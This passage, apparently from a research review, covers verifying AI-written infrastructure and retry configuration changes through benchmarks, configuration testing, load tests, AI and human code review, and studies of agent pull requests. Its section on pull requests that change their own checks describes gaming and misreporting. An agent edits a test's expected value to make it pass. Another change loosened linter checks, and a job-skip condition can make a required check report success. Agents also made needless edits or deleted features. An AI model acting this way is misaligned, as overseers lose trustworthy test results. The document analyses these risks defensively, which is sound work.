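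A team also cannot safely reserve its stricter checks for large edits. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) states that a few changed lines can severely disrupt a network and that a larger change may not affect how it works.

### What experiments count as correct

Researchers have put AI-written configuration through most of these checks, but each experiment defined success differently. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six models write templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building infrastructure from files, and deployed the results to a real cloud account. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) had three models write Terraform files and checked the files without deploying them. Chauhan had models repair faulty files, as did Ghorab,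 Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*.

| Experiment | What counted as success | Without feedback | With feedback or correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 153 CloudFormation tasks | The template deploys in an empty account | 20.8–30.2% | Over 90% within 25 rounds, some with human advice |
| Jouini, 186 Terraform tasks | The file passes validation, preview and a policy check | 14.0–62.4% | 62.9–84.4% with documentation search and up to three more tries |
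| Chauhan, 50 Terraform repairs | The file parses, the scanner's original alarm is gone and there is no new one | 32–50% | 68–92% with up to two more tries |
| Ghorab and colleagues, Kubernetes repairs | The file fits the schema and three scanners raise no alarm | 89.06% for the best model | 98.50% with automatic schema correction |

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to production. After a format check and a schema check, they created the resources in a sandbox account, confirmed that they were working and then deleted them. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed at deployment. The most common error was a parameter without a value, often, it seems, because the model wrote the template as if a network or login key already existed.

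This is good evidence that a valid file may not work at all, but the experiment did not test whether a file that works at first will fail later under load. The sandbox had no users, so a template could have deployed with any retry setting that the schema allows. Other experiments stop even earlier, partly because deployment takes time and money. The unit tests in *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) check the generated template without deploying it, and *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) replaces the cloud with a local emulator.

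A template that deploys may still not be what the user asked for. In a random sample of 51 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that only 25.2% of the final templates had all the required resources and attributes. *Can LLMs Write CI?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 90 files that GPT-4o wrote to define automated builds. The model often had trouble with the intent and details of the request rather than the syntax.

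GPT-4o passed all three of Jouini's checks at the first attempt on 41.4% of tasks, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so on 62.4%. GPT-4o failed 76 tasks at validation and 18 at the policy check, while GPT-5.4 failed 28 at each of these. As models improve, early checks catch fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only a late check, or no check at all, can find. Jouini cautions that the three checks together are not a complete test of production deployment.

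Letting a model see the results of the checks raises the pass rate, but it is harder to tell how much better the configurations are. Chauhan gives the example of a file that left a server's disks unencrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first turned off the server's public address, which looked like a security improvement but did not encrypt the disks. Checkov flagged the missing encryption again, and with that feedback the model made the right repair on its second try. But Checkov supplied both the feedback and the final result, so the 92% in the table measures how often the best model's repairs passed Checkov's checks. Nobody judged whether the repaired files still did what their owners needed.

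A failed check can be just as hard to interpret. After several rounds of repair, GPT-4o still failed Jouini's policy check on 14 tasks. Eleven passed once the model could read the policy, which usually required an arbitrary name that the task didn't mention, such as "example" for a storage bucket. Jouini traced the other three failures to mistakes in the benchmark.

Ghorab and colleagues reached 98.50% with a program that fills in missing required fields with default values and removes invalid sections. A default can satisfy the schema without suiting the service, and neither schema validation nor the scanners would detect the difference. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (Ghorab and Saied, 2026) trains models to detect Kubernetes misconfigurations and again uses scanner results as the correct answers. In its first dataset, a file counts as misconfigured if at least one of three scanners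 flags it and as safe if none does. Unless one of the scanners has a rule about total retry traffic, the model would learn from a file with the change to four attempts that such a value is safe. Scanner rules are a reasonable standard for the security errors these studies mainly cover, but high success rates in the studies don't show that a configuration is safe from overload.

### Testing the values that will go live

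Most of these checks never run the program with its new values. Ordinary tests usually run it with default values, or with values a programmer chose for the test, so they can pass while the production values break the same code. *Configuration Testing* (2019) proposed testing the values an organization is about to deploy by running the code that uses them.

*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) largely automated the idea with a tool that makes a project's existing tests read their settings from the production configuration. Some tests work only with particular values of a setting, for example because the expected answer depends on it. The tool finds these tests by trying several valid values, and doesn't use them to check that setting. When a setting changes, the tool reruns only the tests that use it. The researchers produced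 7,974 tests this way from the test suites of five large systems, including the database HBase and the file system HDFS.

They then reproduced 64 real failures from bug reports. The new tests caught 62, although 11 of these required small manual edits to the tests. In 13 of the 64 cases, a valid value exposed a bug in the code, which no check of the value alone could find. The tests caught 11 of those. The tests also caught a performance problem in which someone had set an HBase value to 2 when it should have been between 0 and 1, and the resulting number of request handlers slowed the system down. The test detected this by comparing the calculated schedule with the expected one.

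The tests did worse on errors that the researchers planted, missing 300 of 1,055. In about a quarter of the misses, the program corrected or hid the bad value, so the error had no visible effect. In the rest, the tests either didn't trigger the effect or couldn't detect it. Many of these effects were performance problems. For instance, a negative block size makes HDFS compress data on every append, which is very slow, but HDFS had no test that measured speed.

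The retry change would probably go undetected in the same way. A test that requires exactly one attempt depends on the old value, so the tool would leave the retry setting out of that test. The remaining tests would run the client with four attempts, receive correct answers and pass. To catch the problem, a test would need a backend with limited capacity, realistic traffic and a criterion such as "the queue is empty ten seconds after a freeze."

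Later work has mostly made configuration testing faster and easier to adopt. *Ctest4J* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) presents a Java framework in which developers specify which settings each test uses. This makes the method more practical, but someone still has to write the performance criteria.

@Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an undated conference article by a Meta engineer, describes Meta's AutoCanary. It tries a new setting in production on some of a service's machines and blocks the change if their health metrics get worse. These trials use real requests instead of invented ones, so they can reveal performance problems, but they can also block harmless changes. In the article's hypothetical example, a harmless change has only a 23% chance of passing six such trials, mostly because one of them is very unreliable. Meta measures reliability by running each trial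 on a setting that no program reads, and skips the trials that fail too often.

AutoCanary chooses its trials by tracking which services read the changed setting, since these are normally the ones at risk. In the retry example, the backend doesn't read its callers' retry settings, so AutoCanary would test the callers. On a normal day, they would show fewer errors than before the change.

### Exposing the fault before the merge

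A load test sends heavy or realistic traffic to a copy of the service. Under normal traffic, the retry change passes because it adds little load. To find the fault, an engineer has to freeze the backend for a few seconds partway through the test and check whether the queue empties afterward.

The test result depends on the length of the freeze. Half a second is too short to cause any retries, so an engineer who tried only that length would conclude that the service was safe. In the retry-storm model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a small enough surge even briefly increases the amount of useful work. An engineer should therefore try several lengths, up to the longest stall that the service ought to survive. When each test takes a day or more, few teams can do this for every pull request.

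The test setup can also give misleading results. If the load generator waits for each response before sending the next request, its traffic drops as soon as the backend slows down, and the overload never builds up. A scaled-down copy of production can produce the opposite error. Suppose the copy has a tenth of the capacity and traffic but keeps the production queue limit of 500 requests. A full queue clears in half a second in production, well within the one-second timeout, but takes five seconds on the copy, so the copy can get stuck in an overload that production would survive. A copy without the layers above the backend also omits the retries those layers would send.

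Replaying recorded traffic gives a load test the real mix of light and heavy requests. But if engineers record and replay requests at the backend, it will get the same 600 per second whatever the new setting is, because the recorded requests don't change when responses are slow. To test the setting, engineers have to record requests where users' traffic enters the system and replay them through callers that run the new configuration. They also have to add a freeze, since a recording from a normal day doesn't contain one, keep replayed payments and messages from reaching real customers, and protect any personal data in the recording.

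Calculating the worst-case load from the attempts allowed at every layer and comparing it with the capacity takes by far the least computation of the options. This check would flag the retry change within a fraction of a second.

Mehan and Saluja propose a less pessimistic formula. If each attempt fails with probability p and the client may retry n times, the average number of attempts per request is

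1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p).

With three retries and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives the 1.0101 attempts per request that made the change look harmless. At 50% it gives 1.875 attempts, or 1,125 requests per second, which is more than the backend can handle. Traffic reaches the backend's capacity at a failure rate of about 42%. For several layers with the same settings, Mehan and Saluja raise the result to the power of the number of layers. Three layers at 50% give about 6.6 attempts per request, compared with the worst case of 64.

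They call this a bound, but it assumes that p stays constant, and they acknowledge that an overloaded service becomes more likely to fail with each wave of retries. As p approaches 1, the result for three layers approaches 64, and a check meant to warn of a collapse should use that larger number.

Either number can greatly overstate the load. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, each with normal traffic at half its capacity, and let clients retry three times, waiting longer each time. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, the formula predicted 10.3 times the normal load, but the simulated load peaked at 1.34 times, mainly because full queues rejected requests. Retries still reduced the share of requests that succeeded, from 55.4% to 41.5%. An alarm based on the formula would have overstated the load almost eightfold, but it would have correctly flagged the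 retries as harmful.

Getting the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Traffic and capacity figures have to come from monitoring and load tests, and retry settings can be hard to find. Mehan and Saluja's program detected retry code in 23 of their 200 projects, but when they searched 30 of the others in full, they found retry code in 10. The program also can't determine values that the software reads from configuration files or its environment at runtime. Overlooking one layer with four attempts makes the calculated worst case a quarter of the true one.

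Many healthy services exceed the worst-case bound, so a team shouldn't block a change just for exceeding it. It could calculate the bound for every pull request that touches retries, and run the load test with a freeze only on those that exceed it.

### When a pull request changes its own checks

A pass also means less when the same pull request edits the checks. Suppose the repository contains a test in which every call fails and the client should send only one request. With the new setting the client sends four, so the test fails. The agent changes the expected number to four, and the test passes. This edit may be legitimate, since the change is supposed to make clients retry. But it removes a limit that somebody had chosen, perhaps after an outage, and the pass now shows only that the edited test is consistent with the new setting.

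This problem isn't unique to agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when code and tests change together, pull requests with agent involvement more often add tests, while those by people alone more often modify or delete existing ones. Adding tests is safer than weakening them, but it may not increase coverage. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, agents' tests increased coverage of the changed code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones.

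An edit to the pipeline that runs the tests can affect every later pull request too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a revision that dealt with an incompatibility between a linter and a newer version of Go. It updated the linter, reduced the number of checks and let the build continue despite linter errors, so a successful build no longer meant that the linter had found no errors.

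A pull request can also disable a check without removing it, since GitHub accepts some skipped checks as passed. A workflow is a file that defines a set of automated jobs. If a filter on file paths keeps a whole workflow from running, any required check in it stays pending and blocks the merge, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. But if a condition inside the workflow skips a single job, GitHub's *Status checks* says the job reports "Success" and doesn't block the merge. Adding such a condition to a required load test could therefore make it pass without running. The build service CircleCI had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* says the company decided not to report them, so that required checks must run.

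Some projects restrict which runs count toward a required check. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, has a separate trigger for testing changes to its workflows. Walther's *workflows/{merge-group,pr}: avoid posting "no PR failures" for pull_request trigger* prevents runs started by this trigger from satisfying the required check.

Such a rule helps protect the pipeline, but a pull request can still change the tests that the pipeline runs. To deal with this, a team can also run the tests from the main version against the new configuration. In the example, the old retry test would fail, and someone would have to decide whether four attempts are acceptable.

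Keeping the checker outside the agent's control may also reduce unnecessary edits. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the feature in the other 20%. When the agents worked with an external checker, it found nothing to fix, and they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The exact percentages are unreliable with only five pull requests, but the difference is large. It also suggests that agents rely heavily on a checker to find problems. If the checker has no rule about load, an agent reviewing the retry change would probably leave the four in place.

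## What AI and human reviewers catch, and which review rules help

A reviewer can ask about load even when no written rule mentions it, but a reviewer who sees only the changed lines has no more information about the backend than a validator has. In spring 2026, human and AI reviewers missed a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A later test suggests that AI reviewers need to see more than the changed files to find such faults.

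### A fault that passed human and AI review

Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic also caches conversations so that the next message takes less computation to process, but drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that if a user returned to a very long conversation after an hour, a single message could use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

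On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to reduce this cost. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. According to Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude kept working but increasingly without any memory of why it was doing what it did, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

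The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, one by hiding the symptom in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10.

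This fault reduced the quality of answers and made some requests more expensive, but Anthropic reports no overload or outage, so it was not a cascading failure. Anthropic also doesn't say in the postmortem whether a person or an AI wrote the change. As in the retry example, the harm begins only after a particular event, and a test that doesn't include the event will pass. Here the event was an idle hour, and in the retry example it was a frozen backend.

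Anthropic later ran its AI review tool on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when the tool had access to all the relevant repositories, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test shows that the code contained enough information for a reviewer to find the bug. But it covered only one bug, which Anthropic chose because earlier reviews had missed it, so it can't show how often Opus 4.7 would find similar bugs. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the same setup raises on harmless pull requests, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the additional repositories.

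Anthropic responded by letting its review tool read more repositories. This would help with the retry change only if one of those repositories recorded the backend's capacity.

### What Anthropic's figures leave open

Clinton's August 2026 account of Anthropic's development process describes a system in which several AI reviewers check each pull request. Each reviewer has a narrow task and can look up past incidents. He argues that narrow reviewers don't share blind spots, so one can catch what another misses. Anthropic also sorts its code into risk tiers, and some codebases always require human approval. Where an AI reviewer may approve a change, the system logs the reviewer's reasons, and people check a sample that favors riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve its comments. Staff also test it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

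The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Clinton attributes the rise to growing confidence in the findings, because the reviewers must now write a proof that each one is valid. He estimates the new system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, the company's chat service.

The share of pull requests that receive comments doesn't measure how many serious bugs the reviewers miss. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) judged 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs known to be present.

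The one-third estimate is closer to what an operator needs to know, but Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at it. The reviewers can look up past incidents, so in a test on those incidents they could find the answers unless someone had removed the records first. The estimate also covers only incidents caused by bugs. A retry count of four isn't a bug in the usual sense, because the program runs exactly as configured.

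Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer service software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. If both figures cover the same period, downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds (0.65 / 2 ≈ 0.33). Clinton doesn't say which pull requests qualified for automatic approval or what else Intercom changed. Downtime is also a poor measure of rare failures, because a vulnerable service may not have collapsed yet.

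### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Benchmarks show more clearly what AI reviewers miss, because the researchers know in advance which changes are faulty. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. Pereira and colleagues did much the same with bugs from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of problems from Python projects. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests.

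| Benchmark | Changes reviewed | Best result | Configuration and load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories | Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% | Left out review comments on non-source files and later fixes for performance |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 pull requests from 11 Python repositories | About 33% of known bugs found | Left out bugs that a reviewer can't infer from the code change |
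| Shen and colleagues | 90 patches for Django | Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of wrong patches and 6% of correct ones | Covered patches to a single web framework |

The large gap between the top two rows probably comes from differences in the models and their tools. The strongest model that Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, and half of their setups made a single model call on the changed lines. Yang and colleagues let agents explore the repository and run code. Figures like these go out of date quickly, since the detection rate in their test rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which came out about five months later.

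Some of the wrong Django patches that the reviewer accepted may have been good enough, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Taken at face value, the results show a modest benefit from the reviewer. If one patch in six is wrong before review, accepting only the patches that Opus 5.5 approves raises the share that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. At the low effort setting, Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches, compared with 45% at the higher setting, and in 18 reviews it approved a patch without any reasoning.

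Human reviewers also reject patches that pass their tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers judged AI patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and would have rejected many.

None of the three benchmarks tests anything like the retry change, and their filters remove much of what makes it difficult. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers would do worse on it than on an average bug. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required project knowledge, other files or a running system. Detection also fell by up to 25.5% in two large private repositories, where 22.8% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public ones.

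Agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. With the retry change, an agent would open the right file at once and find a valid number in it. If it also had the traffic and capacity figures, it could easily calculate the worst-case load.

Adding a human reviewer helps, at least for ordinary bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in this benchmark before the merge, a share set by how the researchers built it. Together with the best agent, they would have caught 82.1%. People were relatively better at spotting hard-to-maintain code, and agents at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems.

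### Whether people trust AI reviews too much

That estimate assumes that people review as carefully with an AI as without one. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them, giving some a GPT-4 review to start from. These developers kept 89% of the AI's findings and concentrated on the places it had pointed to. They found more of the minor problems than developers who worked alone, but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. Participants given a supposed AI review that listed every planted problem also saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

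GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the longest program had 528 lines. But the effect on reviewers' attention could matter for configuration changes. If an AI reviewer comments on the naming and documentation of the retry setting, a person guided by those comments will look at those and may never ask about the backend. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any other problem.

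Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people nine small pull requests, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants agreed with the AI 67% of the time when they saw only the verdict, 89% when they also saw its reasons, and 77% when the tool added detailed explanations next to the relevant lines. The AI's verdict always matched the project's real decision, so the experiment didn't test whether people would also follow a wrong verdict, which is the risk when a dangerous change comes with a convincing justification. The researchers propose testing this in future work.

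Other evidence suggests that developers don't trust AI blindly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed Python files written entirely by people, with some passages labeled as AI-written. The developers examined the labeled passages as thoroughly as the rest and spent more time on them. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. Both studies concern trust in AI-written code, though, and a reviewer who distrusts that code may still rely on an AI's review of it.

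### Scoring the risk of a change

Nobody can review every change with the same care, so some companies use a model to predict which ones are likely to cause an incident. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained such models at Meta on past changes that had led to severe faults. The company can then hold back the riskiest changes for closer inspection. A good model catches many of the harmful changes while flagging few changes overall. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that would cause an incident.

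How useful this is depends on how common incidents are. At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5% of changes to production led to an incident, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 changes are harmful. A model with the accuracy in Meta's example would flag 100 changes, including 30 of the harmful ones, and miss the other 20. If only one change in 1,000 were harmful, more than 99% of the flagged changes would be harmless, and reviewers might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

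Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. Its system, RADAR, combines the score with fixed rules and an AI reviewer. RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. The incident rate among the changes it reviewed was one fiftieth of the rate among other changes.

Much of that difference must come from how RADAR selects changes. In the example with 10% and 60%, an unflagged change is 13.5 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, before anyone has reviewed either. RADAR also accepts many routine edits, such as removing unused code, from tools with a clean record. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. The result is good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of safe changes, but it doesn't show that AI review makes a risky change safe.

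A risk score could easily miss the retry change. The model learns from records that link incidents to the changes that caused them, and the Prime Video researchers kept only changes that engineers had confidently identified as direct triggers. The retry change might do no harm for weeks. If the backend then froze and the service collapsed, engineers might blame the freeze, and the retry change would enter the training data as a safe one. A fixed rule is more dependable here. RADAR does not automatically approve human-written changes that touch certain configuration files and paths, whatever their score.

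### Testing review rules on the retry change

Many teams require a named owner to approve edits to sensitive files. In the retry example, the obvious owner is the team that runs the calling service, since the setting is in its repository. That team wants fewer errors, and the change delivers them. The team that runs the backend would suffer, but it may never hear of the pull request. The rule works only if retry settings, timeouts and routing weights also need approval from the owner of the service that receives the traffic. With several backends, this means several approvals, which is a burden. The approver should also be someone who will have to deal with an outage. Meta applies a similar idea to authors. A person's change qualifies for RADAR only if the author belongs to an on-call rotation, a group that takes turns responding to incidents.

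Requiring configuration changes to have their own pull request prevents an agent from burying the new retry count in a 600-line feature. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, problems were less likely to be detected in larger pull requests and in those that mixed several kinds of files. A separate pull request is also easier to revert, because the feature can stay in place. But the rule doesn't help with the retry change, which is already a single line in its own pull request, and it could even hurt if reviewers treat short changes as harmless.

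A ban on self-approval guarantees a second reader only if the team treats all agents that work for one person as that person. Otherwise, someone could have one agent write the change and another approve it. Even then, a second reader in the retry example would see the same line and could repeat the same reassuring arithmetic about random failures.

Letting an agent propose changes but not apply them limits what it can do by mistake. But if merging a change automatically sends the new values to the live service, an agent that can merge can also apply. A person who controls when the change is applied can pick a quiet hour or start with one calling service. RADAR has a weaker version of this safeguard. After it approves a change from an automated source, it waits for a set time in which a person can still reject it. Neither safeguard reveals that four attempts are too many, because the service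 will look healthy after the change goes live.

These rules decide who looks at a change and when, but they don't supply the missing facts. The author can do that by answering three questions in the pull request. For the retry change, the answers might be:

- **What is the worst-case load?** 600 first attempts × 4 = 2,400 requests per second, against a measured capacity of 1,000.
- **Who shares the backend?** All the services that call it, with the number of attempts each one makes and any retries in the layers above.
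- **How do we undo the change?** Set the number of attempts back to one, with the time this takes to reach every client.

The answer to the load question reveals the problem immediately, but the backend's owner needn't reject the change. They could accept four attempts if retries never add more than 10% to normal traffic, which would limit the load to 660 requests per second. Reducing the attempts to two without that limit would not be enough, because 1,200 requests per second is still above capacity.

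The question about undoing the change matters because the later the change is undone, the longer recovery takes. By the sixth second in the earlier example, 6,800 requests were waiting. If every client went back to one attempt at that moment, the backend would clear them in 17 seconds. If the corrected setting took another ten minutes to reach the clients, and the queue had no limit, almost 847,000 requests would be waiting, and clearing them would take about 35 minutes.

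An agent will often write these answers itself, and a wrong answer could be worse than none. In one task that Yang and colleagues examined, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was meant to do. So the traffic and capacity figures should come with a date and a link to the monitoring data or load test, so that the reviewer can check them without relying on the agent. If nobody knows the capacity, the author should say so, and the reviewer can ask for a load test before approving.

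### Whether sign-off becomes a bottleneck or a formality

Requiring more approvals makes changes wait longer. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code per change roughly doubled, mostly because of AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Clinton reports that Anthropic's teams, too, could soon move only as fast as people could review code.

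Reviewers under this pressure may start to approve changes out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public repositories. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories went down over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

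The researchers favor habituation as the explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code directly, so they can't rule out that it got better. If it did, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of reviewers often worried that relying on AI tools would make reviews shallower. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on comments by practitioners, describes how this problem could get worse over time, because people who review superficially learn less about the code and so become worse reviewers.

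These are good reasons not to require careful human approval for every change, but they are weaker when applied to the few settings that determine how much traffic a shared service receives. Merging routine changes the way RADAR does could give reviewers more time for these settings. A team could add even fewer approvals by asking the backend's owner to approve only changes that raise the worst-case load above capacity, but it would need reliable figures to identify those changes.

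Even then, an owner may approve without looking. Approval rates alone can't show this, because a careful reviewer also approves most changes when the changes are good. Anthropic's method for testing new AI reviewers would also work for people. A team could occasionally submit a retry change with a capacity figure that doesn't match the monitoring data, block it from going live, and record how often the owner notices the mismatch.

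## Repository studies and surveys: how often agents change infrastructure and how often outages are reported

An approval rule can stop a dangerous setting only if someone looks at the change before it merges. In public repositories in the summer of 2025, roughly half of the agent pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files were merged with no recorded comment or review from anyone but their author. In company surveys from 2026, most engineering leaders reported incidents linked to AI. Neither kind of research shows which changes led to which outages.

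### Pull requests that mix code and deployment files

Soualhi and Suleiman examined 26,999 merged pull requests from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 21,855 came from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by six agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. The rest, 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people, came from MOSAIC-3M.

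The study appeared in October 2026, but every pull request in it dates from June or July 2025, so the agents are more than a year older than current ones. The researchers could not simply add newer data because GitHub does not supply file lists for very large pull requests, and by March 2026 almost 66% of the AIDev records lacked them. Missing file lists also excluded 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests from the AIDev part of the study's sample.

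A program classified the changed files by path and name, separating deployment files (build pipelines, container definitions, automation scripts and infrastructure as code) from application files and tests. A pull request counted as mixed if it changed both application and deployment files. In AIDev, 4.48% of the agents' pull requests were mixed, as were 4.55% of those in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30% of the pull requests by people. Another 4.43% and 5.29% of the agents' pull requests, respectively, changed deployment files but no application files, bringing the totals that changed deployment files to about 9% and 10%.

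The close agreement between the datasets is partly a coincidence. Codex wrote more than three quarters of the AIDev pull requests, and only 1.87% of its work was mixed, compared with 15.44% of Copilot's. Without Codex and the incomplete Claude Code records, the AIDev share would be about 13%. In MOSAIC-3M, however, Copilot's share was only 4.55%. A company that uses one agent can't assume that the 4.5% figure applies to it.

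Between 72% and 77% of mixed pull requests changed the pipelines that build and test software, while 7% to 10% changed infrastructure as code, the files that declare servers and networks. Across both datasets, agents changed application code and infrastructure as code together in about 105 pull requests.

The retry change would not count as a mixed pull request, because it edits a single file and a mixed pull request needs at least two. Depending on where the file is stored, the program would class the change as application configuration, infrastructure or routine maintenance, a category that also includes documentation edits. The 4.5% measures how often agents combined two kinds of work, so the share of their changes that affected serving configuration could be higher or lower.

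### Slower merges and missing reviews

Mixed pull requests tend to be larger, which could delay them regardless of which files they change. To account for this, Soualhi and Suleiman paired them with pull requests that changed only application code. The two in each pair had to come from the same agent, affect the same part of a repository and use the same family of programming languages. Either both changed tests or neither did. When several candidates qualified, they chose the one with the closest number of application files. They dropped about 30% of the mixed pull requests because these were too large to match, which left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M.

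In AIDev, the mixed pull requests took 3.24 times as long to merge as the others (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 4.12). Their median time was 16.6 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the others. The median difference within a pair was only about 50 minutes, much smaller than the 13-hour gap between the two medians. In MOSAIC-3M, the mixed pull requests had no significant delay and were estimated to merge slightly faster.

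In AIDev, edits to build pipelines took the longest to merge, followed by edits to infrastructure as code. The kind of mixed pull request that most resembles a configuration change, in which an agent changed an application's settings and deployment files but not its source code, merged the fastest. Its median time was 1.13 hours, less than for application code alone, though many of these pull requests were probably routine edits to lists of software packages.

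Soualhi and Suleiman call a merge silent if nobody except the author left a comment or a formal review, not counting bots. The table gives the share of silent merges in the matched pairs.

| Author and dataset | Application code only | Application code and deployment files |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

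In AIDev, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to merge silently when they included deployment files. In MOSAIC-3M they appeared more likely to, but the evidence there is weaker. There is no consistent sign that reviewers neglect agents' deployment edits more than agents' other work. The difference between agents and people is much larger. In MOSAIC-3M, agents' mixed pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to merge silently.

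Silent merges were also fast. Mixed pull requests by agents that were merged silently took a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and just under 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. Those that people reviewed took a median of about 50 and 16 hours, respectively. A silent change to a build pipeline may also weaken the automated checks that could have made up for the missing review.

A maintainer might give an agent a task, check the result carefully and merge it without writing anything, so a silent merge does not prove that nobody read the change. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore separately analyzed 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M, mixed or not, from contributors with no formal role in the project. Human reviewers looked at 82.7% of those written by people and 63.6% of those written by agents.

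After adjustment for size, tests and the repository's popularity, agent authorship reduced the odds of a human review by 63.7%. The share of pull requests with a review fell by 19 percentage points, from 82.7% to 63.6%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they fell from about 4.8 (82.7 / 17.3) to about 1.7 (63.6 / 36.4).

The study covers only merged pull requests, so it can't show how many harmful changes reviewers stopped. It also doesn't cover what happened to the software after the merge.

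### A newer count of infrastructure changes

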